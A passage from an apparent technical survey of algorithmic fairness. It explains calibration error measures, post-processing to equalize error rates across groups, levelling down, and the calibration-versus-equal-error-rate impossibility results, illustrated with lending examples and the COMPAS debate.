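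Fitting separate maps also leaves less held-out data for each group. An estimate from $n$ low scorers in B has an expected squared error of $0.35\times0.65/n$, while the shared map's squared error for them is $0.0625^2=0.0039$. B's own map therefore has a lower expected error for these low scorers only if the corrector has more than 58 of them. That number is for a single score level with a large gap, and a smaller gap would require more cases. With less data, a corrector can share the slope $a$ across groups and fit only the shift $b$ separately.

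The same problem recurs in any subgroup that the corrector did not separate out, such as older women within B. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, note that Platt and temperature scaling do not guarantee calibration within subgroups. In practice, however, they found that ordinary maps sometimes did nearly as well as algorithms designed to calibrate subgroups.

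### Expected calibration error and its jump

The usual measure of what remains to be repaired is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a score and the true rate at that score:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=E\,|q(S)-S|.$$

For B before its repair, this is $0.7\times0.15=0.105$, which is also the mean absolute change the repair makes. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the two are always equal if the repair replaces every score with its true rate. But a much smaller change may be enough to calibrate a predictor.

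Suppose half of a population has outcome 0 and score $0.5-e$, and the other half has outcome 1 and score $0.5+e$, where $e$ is small and positive. The true rate at each score is 0 or 1, so the ECE is $0.5-e$. Yet moving every score by $e$, to 0.5, makes the predictions perfectly calibrated. With $e=0.01$, the ECE is 0.49 but the necessary change is only 0.01. As $e$ shrinks to zero, the ECE approaches 0.5, but at $e=0$ it is 0.

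In practice most people's scores are unique, so analysts group scores into bins and compare the average score with the average outcome in each. The measured error therefore depends on the choice of bins. In the example, ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5 and give an error of 0.49. With fifteen bins, everybody falls in the middle bin and the error is 0. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins. Hansen and colleagues used ten, but also reported a smoothed version of the error because the binned one depends on where the boundaries fall.

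A finite sample can also make a model that gives everyone the same score look better calibrated than one that reports the true probabilities. Suppose 100 people have slightly different true probabilities, all near 0.5. If a model reports them exactly, each score appears only once and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so its measured ECE without bins is close to 0.5. A model that gives everyone 0.5 would have a measured ECE of about 0.04. Researchers call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs one for yes-or-no outcomes, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared form of binned error is truthful as long as the choice of bins does not depend on the outcomes. Someone who picks a calibration map by its ordinary ECE may be picking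 the map that flattens the scores most.

### The smallest repair

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran avoid the jump by measuring the smallest repair directly. Their distance from calibration is the smallest mean absolute change that makes a predictor calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(S)=\min_{S'\text{ calibrated}}E\,|S'-S|.$$

In the example it is $e$. The new score $S'$ may use any feature, so it can separate people who share an old score. The distance therefore can't be determined from scores and outcomes alone.

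A version of their proof shows why, using two populations that look identical to someone who sees only scores and outcomes. In both, half the people score 0.45, and 55% of them have the outcome. The other half score 0.55, and 45% of them have it. In the first population, nothing distinguishes people with the same score, so the smallest repair gives everyone 0.5, a change of 0.05. In the second, a feature identifies a tenth of the high scorers, who never have the outcome, and a tenth of the low scorers, who always do. Everyone else has an even chance. Swapping the scores of those two tenths calibrates the predictor with an average change of only 0.01.

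Someone without access to the features can still find a range for the distance from calibration. The lower distance is the smallest value consistent with the data. The upper distance is the size of the smallest repair by a calibration map, which is 0.05 in both populations. The upper distance matters more to this person because they can only apply a map. It is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width. With fifteen bins, the width is 0.067, so the binned ECE of 1.3 percentage points that Guo and colleagues reported after temperature scaling shows only that the confidence scores were within about 0.08 of calibration.

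*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the exact distance is NP-hard even when the features are available, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. A good approximation is feasible when the population is fully known. Estimating the distance from a sample requires a sample size that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct feature combinations, and detailed personal records have an enormous number of combinations.

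Smooth calibration error is much easier to estimate:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_w E[w(S)(Y-S)],$$

where the weight $w$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and changes by no more than the score does. If $w$ could jump freely, it would be $+1$ wherever scores are too low and $-1$ wherever they are too high, and the result would be the ECE. The limit prevents two nearly equal scores from getting opposite weights. In the example with $e=0.01$, smooth calibration error is 0.0049. It is always within a factor of two of the lower distance, and a linear program computes it from a sample. It says less about the upper distance, which can be as large as four times the square root of the lower one. A smooth error of 0.01 is therefore compatible, as far as these bounds go, with an upper distance of 0.57.

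*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that smooth error is also nearly truthful for a sequence of $T$ forecasts if the analyst subtracts $T^{-\alpha}$ from the error, with $\alpha$ between 0 and ½, as a small allowance for chance, and counts negative results as zero.

### Calibration and the loss that a simple correction could remove

Only a corrector who knows the true rates and can use a map of any shape gets the full gain from recalibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, ask how much a simple correction could gain. They allow any new score $S+\eta(S)$ between 0 and 1 in which the adjustment $\eta$ changes by no more than the score does. If $R$ is the largest reduction in mean squared error that such a correction can achieve, then

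$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\le R\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

The proof expands one square. The adjustment lowers the error by

$$2E[(Y-S)\eta(S)]-E[\eta(S)^2].$$

The first expectation is at most the smooth calibration error, and the second term can only reduce the gain, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let $w$ be the weight that attains the smooth error. The adjustment $\mathrm{smCE}\cdot w(S)$ then gives a gain of at least $2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2-\mathrm{smCE}^2=\mathrm{smCE}^2$. Clipping the new scores to between 0 and 1 never makes them worse. A similar result holds for log loss, with the adjustment applied to the logit.

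In the two-score example with $e=0.01$, the best simple correction removes 0.0097 of the error, just under the upper bound of 0.0098. A map that jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 0.5 would remove the entire error of 0.24. A score can therefore be very close to calibrated and still contain information that a less restricted map could use. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) extends the link to other proper losses by adding a little random noise to the scores, and proves that its bound is tight up to constant factors. In the example, noise much wider than $e$ would make the two scores hard to tell apart, so the jump would remove little of the error.

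The theorem also helps explain which models need repair. The scikit-learn guide said logistic regression is well calibrated because it minimizes log loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature, spread evenly from −3 to 1 among people without the outcome and from −1 to 3 among equally many people with it. Everyone between −1 and 1 has a true probability of 0.5, but the fitted curve rises steadily through that range. A simple correction would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot make it because its logit must be a straight line in the feature. A deep network can represent such a correction in an extra layer, so training has probably already made it if the training data are plentiful. The overconfident networks of 2017 had nearly memorized small datasets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new cases.

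Someone correcting a vendor's model can test its calibration without knowing how it was trained. They can fit a simple map to the model's predictions on half of the held-out data and check whether it lowers the loss on the other half. A lower loss shows that the model was miscalibrated. If the loss does not fall, a different simple map might still have worked, but if none can lower mean squared error by more than 0.0001, smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

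## Equalizing error rates with group-specific thresholds, 2012 to 2016

In the two-group lending example, the scores are calibrated in both groups, but the lender approves 80% of the people in A who would repay and only 63% of those in B. Between 2012 and 2016, researchers worked out which decisions to change to close that gap, and how much doing so reduces accuracy.

### Reversing the least certain decisions

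Some classifiers have a "reject option" and make no prediction when a case is too uncertain. *Decision theory for discrimination-aware classification* (Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, 2012) used group membership to decide those cases. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes the version in IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360. Within a band around the threshold, that version gives everyone in the disadvantaged group the favorable decision and everyone in the advantaged group the unfavorable one, and it leaves decisions outside the band unchanged.

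If the threshold is 0.5 and the band extends a distance $w$ on either side, the lender approves people in B who score above $0.5-w$ and people in A who score above $0.5+w$. Reversing the decision for someone with true probability $p$ reduces the expected number of correct decisions by $|2p-1|$, which is at most $2w$ if the scores are accurate.

Because one number sets both thresholds, the band removes approvals in A whenever it adds them in B, even if the lender could leave A's decisions unchanged. It also needs finely spread scores. In the lending example, everyone's score is 0.3 away from the threshold, so the band contains either nobody or everybody. If it contains everybody, the lender approves all of B, refuses all of A and gets 44% of decisions right.

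### The best rule a corrector can derive

Hardt and colleagues looked for the best of all possible corrections. They call a new decision "derived" if it depends only on the old score or decision, the person's group and chance. If the model returns only a yes or no, a derived rule for two groups has just four parameters. Let $\alpha_g$ be the probability that someone in group $g$ whom the model approved stays approved, and $\beta_g$ the probability that someone whom it refused becomes approved. The new rates are

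$$\mathrm{TPR}'_g=\alpha_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g+\beta_g(1-\mathrm{TPR}_g),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}'_g=\alpha_g\,\mathrm{FPR}_g+\beta_g(1-\mathrm{FPR}_g).$$

Each group's true and false positive rates are linear in the parameters, and so is the expected loss, whatever costs the lender assigns to the two kinds of error. Equalized odds adds two linear equations, so the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) extends this kind of correction to more than two outcomes and adds a constraint on how many cases a rule may leave undecided.

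In the lending example, the best equalized-odds rule approves none of A's low scorers and all of B's high scorers, so $\beta_A=0$ and $\alpha_B=1$. Two equations remain:

$$0.8\,\alpha_A=0.632+0.368\,\beta_B,\qquad 0.2\,\alpha_A=0.097+0.903\,\beta_B.$$

With $\alpha_A=0.824$ and $\beta_B=0.075$, the lender withdraws approval from a random 17.6% of A's high scorers and approves a random 7.5% of B's low scorers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 65.9% and a false positive rate of 16.5%.

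The correction also makes repayment rates among approved people unequal. The rate was originally 80% in both groups, but it is now 80% in A and only 71% in B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomized post-processing as a first step because it isolates the conflict that remains once error rates are equal.

Equal opportunity drops the second equation, so the lender can choose any common true positive rate. Each approval it withdraws in A removes an expected 0.8 of A's 50 repayers, which lowers the rate there by 1.6 percentage points. Each approval it adds in B gains an expected 0.2 of B's 38 repayers, which raises the rate there by about 0.5 points. Withdrawing approvals in A therefore closes the gap with about a third as many changed decisions, and the most accurate rule makes only those changes.

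| Rule | Decisions changed (of 200) | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 80% / 63% | 20% / 9.7% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity by lowering A | 10.5 | 63% / 63% | 15.8% / 9.7% | 76.8% |
| Equal opportunity by raising B | 32 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 51% | 70.4% |
| Equalized odds | 14.1 | 65.9% / 65.9% | 16.5% / 16.5% | 75.8% |

### ROC curves and random thresholds

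With a finer score, the lender can choose a threshold for each group. Each threshold gives a point on a graph of the group's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis). As the threshold falls, the point moves from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. This path is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the upper left corner.

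Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, or height, on every group's ROC curve. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds requires the same point on every curve, but two curves may meet only at their ends or at a point that is bad for the lender. Hardt and colleagues solve this problem with random thresholds. A lender that uses one threshold with probability $p$ and another the rest of the time gets error rates on the straight line between the two corresponding points. Randomizing therefore lets each group reach any point between the diagonal and its curve, with any dents in the curve bridged by straight lines. These regions always overlap, and the best common point lies on the upper edge of the overlap, which follows the lowest curve at each false positive rate. Equalized odds therefore limits every group to the accuracy that the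 score achieves for the group it predicts worst.

In the lending example, each group's curve has two straight segments. The equalized-odds solution is the point where A's first segment crosses B's second. Only the corners correspond to fixed thresholds, so even equal opportunity requires randomizing some decisions here. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) chooses rates directly from each group's region instead of searching over thresholds.

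Random decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect. A's 50 high scorers look identical to the lender, yet about nine of them are randomly denied loans. With two thresholds, an applicant just above the upper one is always approved, while someone a point below may have only a small chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) contrasts such threshold methods with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Many random rules produce the same two rates. Hardt and colleagues choose the one that exposes the fewest people to chance. A lender could instead let the probability of approval rise gradually with the score, which would expose more people to chance but give applicants with similar scores similar odds.

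A corrector can also remove the randomness afterwards. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this by giving each person their more probable decision, which may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the fairness constraint. This works when nearly everyone's probability is already close to 0 or 1. In the lending example, it would turn an 82.4% chance of approval into certain approval and a 7.5% chance into certain refusal, which restores the original decisions and gaps.

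*Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) proves that a group's fixed threshold can move one way and then back as the corrector reduces the gap it allows between groups, even if the score is the best possible one in each group. An applicant could lose a loan under a mild fairness requirement and regain it under a stricter one.

### How close a derived rule comes to the best

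Hardt and colleagues prove that if the starting score is the best possible predictor, a corrector loses nothing by ignoring the features. They replace any rule that uses all the features with one that applies the same rule to a stand-in, drawn at random from people with the applicant's group and true probability of repaying. Once the group and that probability are known, the features carry no further information about whether the applicant will repay, so the new rule produces the same joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. It has the same loss and error rates but needs only the score, the group and a random draw. The proof applies to every criterion that depends only on that joint distribution, including demographic parity.

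Real scores fall short of the best predictor, and the first section gave the resulting bound: an added loss of at most $2\sqrt2\,d$, where $d$ is the largest gap between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, given group and outcome. To see where it comes from, suppose the best equalized-odds rule has false positive rate $f$ and true positive rate $t$. Apply its thresholds to the actual score. In each group both rates move by at most $d$, so each group can reach a false positive rate no higher than $f+d$ with a true positive rate no lower than $t-d$. Chance can always make a rule worse, so every group can meet at exactly $(f+d,\;t-d)$. (If that point is worse than guessing, a suitable lottery for everyone does at least as well.)

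Hardt and colleagues find a common point by a different construction and bound its straight-line distance from $(f,t)$, which is where the factor $2\sqrt2$ arises. Tracking the two rates separately gives a better constant. If every wrong decision costs 1, the added loss is at most

$$d\,P(Y=0)+d\,P(Y=1)=d.$$

With $d=0.05$, accuracy is then at most 5 percentage points below that of the best equalized-odds rule, compared with the 14 that the published constant allows. This guarantee compares two fair rules and does not limit how much accuracy either loses relative to the uncorrected model. Hardt and colleagues recommend their correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

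### The FICO study

To see the costs on real scores, Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which they treat as FICO scores, the standard US measure of creditworthiness. The scores run from 300 to 850 and cover four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counts as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender makes money on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have paid.

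| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group's threshold is the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

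The race-blind rule earned only 0.7% less profit than thresholds fitted to each group's own default rates. But it made loans much harder to get for Black applicants who would not default than for their white or Asian counterparts. Under demographic parity, loans were easier to get for these Black applicants than for the other two groups. Equal opportunity reduced profit by less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did. Equalized odds reduced it by more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the scores predicted default best for white applicants and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy.

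These percentages illustrate the method but are poor estimates of what a bank would lose. A threshold at which 18% of people default on some account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. The ordering may be more robust than the percentages, but it also depends on how the groups' curves differ.

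Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in all four groups to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria partly by the incentive they create. The correction shifts the burden of mistakes from the people whom the model predicts badly to the lender, which loses profit until it predicts them better.

### Levelling down

The most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity in the lending example takes loans away from ten or eleven people in A, about eight of whom would have repaid, and gives no new loans to anyone in B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that standard methods do it by default. A fairness criterion requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set their level. The corrector then picks the most accurate model that satisfies the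 criterion, and changing uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. They ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, on the Adult dataset of US census records, with deeper decision trees than the default. For each of three criteria, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Developers often overlook this because they usually report only the gap.

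The objection is strongest in medicine. If a screening model misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients, a hospital can shrink the gap by flagging fewer white patients. More cancers then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits. Someone who values equality above everything else could accept this, and American courts have accepted similar remedies. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them.

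Lending can be different, because money is limited. Suppose the lender can make only 80 loans, as many as it made originally. Equal opportunity then moves about eight loans from A to B, so B benefits from A's loss, and both groups have a true positive rate of 67%. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when a resource is scarce, and give college athletics budgets as an example. But they point out that a classifier has no information about how much of the resource is available. They also concede that a developer might temporarily lower a model's performance to force its owner to improve it, but doubt that enforcing a fairness criterion is enough to achieve this. Hardt and colleagues make a similar argument about incentives.

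Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. In the lending example, requiring a true positive rate of at least 70% leaves decisions for A unchanged and approves 13 more people in B. Accuracy is 76.1%, compared with 76.8% from lowering A's rate, and a gap of 10 points remains between the groups' true positive rates. On the Adult data, they found that raising women's rate of positive decisions to men's reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Raising it only to its level under ordinary parity, with men's rate unchanged, reduced accuracy less. They showed these trade-offs on the training data because test data would have added noise to the curves. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit, makes such minimums easy to impose, for example a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in every group on a set of skin images. It also has an option that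 rules out levelling down.

Whoever corrects the model must still choose what to guarantee and how high to set the minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up is a family of criteria. A minimum approval rate of 40% would add 10 loans in B, whereas the minimum true positive rate added 13. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would get without any fairness requirement. In the lending example, that means raising B to 80%, which is the most expensive rule in the table.

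Approving more people for loans also does not always help them. Of the 32 people in B who gain loans under that rule, about 26 would default. An unnecessary scan is usually a small harm compared with a missed cancer, but a default can damage a borrower's credit for years. Levelling up is therefore harder to justify in lending than in screening.

Regulators can run into the same problem. A legal settlement required Meta to show ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system improved the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

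### When error rates differ because risks differ

Another objection is that unequal error rates may not indicate any fault in the model. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to jail or release defendants before trial. Here the positive decision is detention, and the outcome is a violent crime if released. Let $p$ be a defendant's true risk and $c$ the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented. Society's expected gain is

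$$E[D\,(p-c)],$$

which is largest if the court detains everyone with $p\ge c$, whatever their group. Under demographic parity, the best rule detains the riskiest share of each group, which generally means a different threshold for each.

Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to group-specific thresholds. Suppose a court detains some low-risk people in a group while releasing riskier ones. Releasing a low-risk person lowers the false positive rate by more than detaining a high-risk person raises it. The court could therefore release some of the low-risk people, detain a larger number of high-risk people, and prevent more crime at the same false positive rate. So an optimal rule must detain the people in each group whose risk is above that group's threshold and release the rest.

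Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how fairness constraints would affect detention and violent crime, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a risk model they trained themselves. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. A single threshold would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. Equalizing these false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. For demographic parity, which equalizes detention rates, the figures were 9% and 17%.

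The gaps arise because an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, while the court's standard concerns only the person at the threshold. In the lending example, both groups face the same standard, but a larger share of B's repayers have low scores. Gaps can arise even when base rates are equal. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the extremes, a high threshold will usually detain a larger share of that group, including a larger share of its harmless members.

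Corbett-Davies and colleagues take equal treatment to mean using the same threshold for everyone. With group-specific thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, which would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) add that equalizing error rates can harm members of every group, because it means treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. They allow exceptions, since different lending standards for different groups might improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a diverse student body may benefit all students. In the journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness constraints typically produce policies that are worse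 on every goal than some available alternative. They would rather have decision-makers state those goals and weigh them directly.

The argument for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates. Courts observe arrests, not crimes, and heavier policing of minority neighborhoods can make Black defendants look riskier relative to white defendants than they are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this less serious for violent crime than for minor offenses. They also show that a calibrated score can conceal deliberate discrimination. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains everyone with a risk score above 30%. An official who wants to free all white defendants ignores their records and scores each of them at 20%, but uses Black defendants' records to score them at 10%, 20% or 40%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold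 is the same, but the court detains only Black defendants.

Error rates cannot settle where a gap comes from either. Hardt and colleagues prove this by giving exact distributions to the two scenarios described in the first section. Each involves a population of two equal groups, $G=1$ and $G=-1$, whose base rates are 88% and 12%. In the first, the model sees a feature $X$ that equals 1 for people with the outcome and −1 for people without it, plus bell-shaped noise. The most accurate score is $X+G$, which profiles people by group. In the second population, the model sees only wealth $W$, and a person's chance of the outcome is

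$$P(Y=1\mid W)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2W}},$$

whatever their group. The most accurate score is simply $W$, but one group is richer.

Hardt and colleagues choose each group's wealth distribution to match the distribution of $X+G$ in the first population. The two populations therefore look identical to anyone who sees only score, group and outcome. In both, the best equalized-odds correction subtracts $G$ from the score. In the first population, this leaves $X$ and stops the profiling. In the second, it gives two equally wealthy people, with the same chance of repaying, different scores because of their group. Someone who considers the correction right in one case and wrong in the other has to know what the features mean and how they came to differ between groups.

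## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict, 2016 to 2017

Broward County, Florida, used a commercial risk score called COMPAS, mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial. COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared these ratings with new arrests in the two years after each defendant was scored, counting every score above 4 as higher risk. This table is based on counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

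| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, relied on the last row, where defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at similar rates in both races, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both. The company, later renamed Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the different base rates. Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the individual scores were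 also approximately calibrated by race.

The COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women rated high risk (8 to 10) reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A separate calibration map for each sex could have fixed this, but it would not have settled the dispute about race.

ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the overall two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the figures in the last row but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders.

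### An identity for yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova showed that both sides' measurements could be right. Let $\mu$ be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people with the positive decision who have the outcome. Here the positive decision is the higher-risk label. True positives make up a share $\mu\,\mathrm{TPR}$ of the group and false positives a share $(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, and the ratio of the two is $\mathrm{PPV}/(1-\mathrm{PPV})$. Rearranging gives

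$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (63%) and true positive rate (72%) for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 45% for Black defendants and about 27% for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore explains most of the gap that ProPublica found.

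Equalizing the error rates would have moved the disparity to the last row of the table. If both groups had the overall error rates in ProPublica's data (32% false positives and 37% false negatives), 67% of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would have reoffended, compared with 56% of white defendants given the same label. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to treat the label differently depending on the defendant's race.

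Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and preferred to count only scores above 7. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at that cutoff too.

### The line on which calibrated scores must lie

The identity applies to decisions at one cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, using average scores in place of error rates. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average shortfall from 1 among people with it:

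$$c_{fp}=E[S\mid Y=0],\qquad c_{fn}=E[1-S\mid Y=1].$$

If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates. In the two-group lending example, both rates are 0.32 in group A, and they are 0.26 and 0.42 in group B.

If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the base rate. People without the outcome contribute $(1-\mu)c_{fp}$ to that average, and people with it contribute $\mu(1-c_{fn})$, so

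$$(1-\mu)\,c_{fp}+\mu\,(1-c_{fn})=\mu,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad c_{fn}=\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,c_{fp}.$$

This is a straight line through the origin on a graph with $c_{fp}$ on the horizontal axis and $c_{fn}$ on the vertical. Every calibrated score for the group lies on it. A perfect score is at the origin, and a score that gives everyone the base rate is at the far end, where $c_{fp}=\mu$ and $c_{fn}=1-\mu$. The slope depends only on the base rate: it is 1 for A and 1.63 for B. Two groups with the same error rates would be at the same point, but lines with different slopes meet only at the origin. Calibrated scores can therefore have equal generalized error rates in both groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

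The proof uses only each group's average score, so the conflict remains even if we weaken calibration to require only that this average equal the group's base rate. Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that it remains even if the average score differs from the base rate by the same amount in both groups.

Full calibration also explains the gap in the example. Among people scored $s$, a share $s$ have the outcome, so both $\mu c_{fn}$ and $(1-\mu)c_{fp}$ equal $E[S(1-S)]$, which is the mean squared error. This error is 0.16 in both groups. Dividing it by the base rate $\mu$ gives a $c_{fn}$ of 0.32 in A, where the base rate is 0.5, and 0.42 in B, where a smaller share of people, 0.38, repay.

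Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose calibration and the two equalities hold to within a relative error $\varepsilon$, and let

$$f(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\;3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right).$$

Then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the outcome in each group have an average score of at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$. With a tolerance of 1%, $f$ is 0.105. The base rates in the lending example differ by 0.12, so repayers would need an average score of nearly 0.9. Their actual averages are 0.68 in A and 0.58 in B.

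The averaging argument that Smola and Smola use gives a simpler bound. If scores are right on average in each group, and neither generalized rate differs between groups by more than $\varepsilon$, then in each group

$$c_{fp}+c_{fn}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}.$$

In B the two rates add up to 0.68. Unless better prediction lowers that sum, at least one gap between the groups must be 0.08 or more. The actual gaps are 0.06 and 0.10, so the best compromise would shrink the larger one by only about a fifth.

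### Withholding scores to equalize one cost

Since both rates cannot be equal, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked what a corrector can equalize without giving up calibration. They let the corrector choose a cost for each group,

$$g=a\,c_{fp}+b\,c_{fn},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are not negative and at least one is positive. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ compares only generalized false negative rates. The constants can differ between groups. As a calibrated score moves along its group's line away from the origin, its cost rises steadily, so each achievable cost corresponds to exactly one point on the line.

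Suppose group 1 has the higher cost and nobody can build a better calibrated predictor for it. The only way to equalize costs is then to make group 2's scores worse. The corrector picks a random share $\alpha$ of group 2 and gives these people the group's base rate instead of their scores. If $\bar g_2$ is the cost of giving everyone in group 2 the base rate, the required share is

$$\alpha=\frac{g_1-g_2}{\bar g_2-g_2}.$$

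The new scores stay calibrated because people drawn at random from a group have the outcome at the group's base rate. The correction is possible only if $g_1\le\bar g_2$. Otherwise, even withholding every score in group 2 would not raise that group's cost enough.

In the lending example, equalizing generalized false negative rates means making A's scores worse. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 would raise A's rate to 0.5, so the corrector must withhold the score from

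$$\alpha=\frac{0.42-0.32}{0.5-0.32}\approx 56\%$$

of the group (before rounding the rates). A's mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.21, and nobody in B gets a better prediction. A's generalized false positive rate also climbs to 0.42, so the gap in that rate widens from 0.06 to 0.16. If A's base rate had been 60%, giving everyone the base rate would have produced a false negative rate of only 0.40, and the correction would have been impossible.

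Equalizing a different error measure can switch which group has scores withheld. Generalized false positive rates are 0.32 in group A and 0.26 in group B, so equalizing those instead would require withholding scores from about 51% of group B.

Equal generalized rates also do not make the decisions equal. The lender approves only scores above 0.5, so it would refuse everyone in A whose score the corrector had withheld. A's true positive rate would fall from 80% to 35%, below B's 63%. If the lender also approved scores of exactly 0.5, that rate would be 91%. A corrector who cares who gets a loan should therefore check the decisions as well as the average scores.

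Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated correction has lower error rates, since the required cost fixes the point on the line. They still found the result unsatisfactory, because the correction equalizes costs by harming one group and a coin flip decides which members lose their predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues later called this kind of harm levelling down. A different method might spread the loss more evenly within the group, but it could not reduce the total. If a second, distinct cost constraint is added, the impossibility theorem applies again, since a calibrated predictor can satisfy both constraints only if it is perfect.

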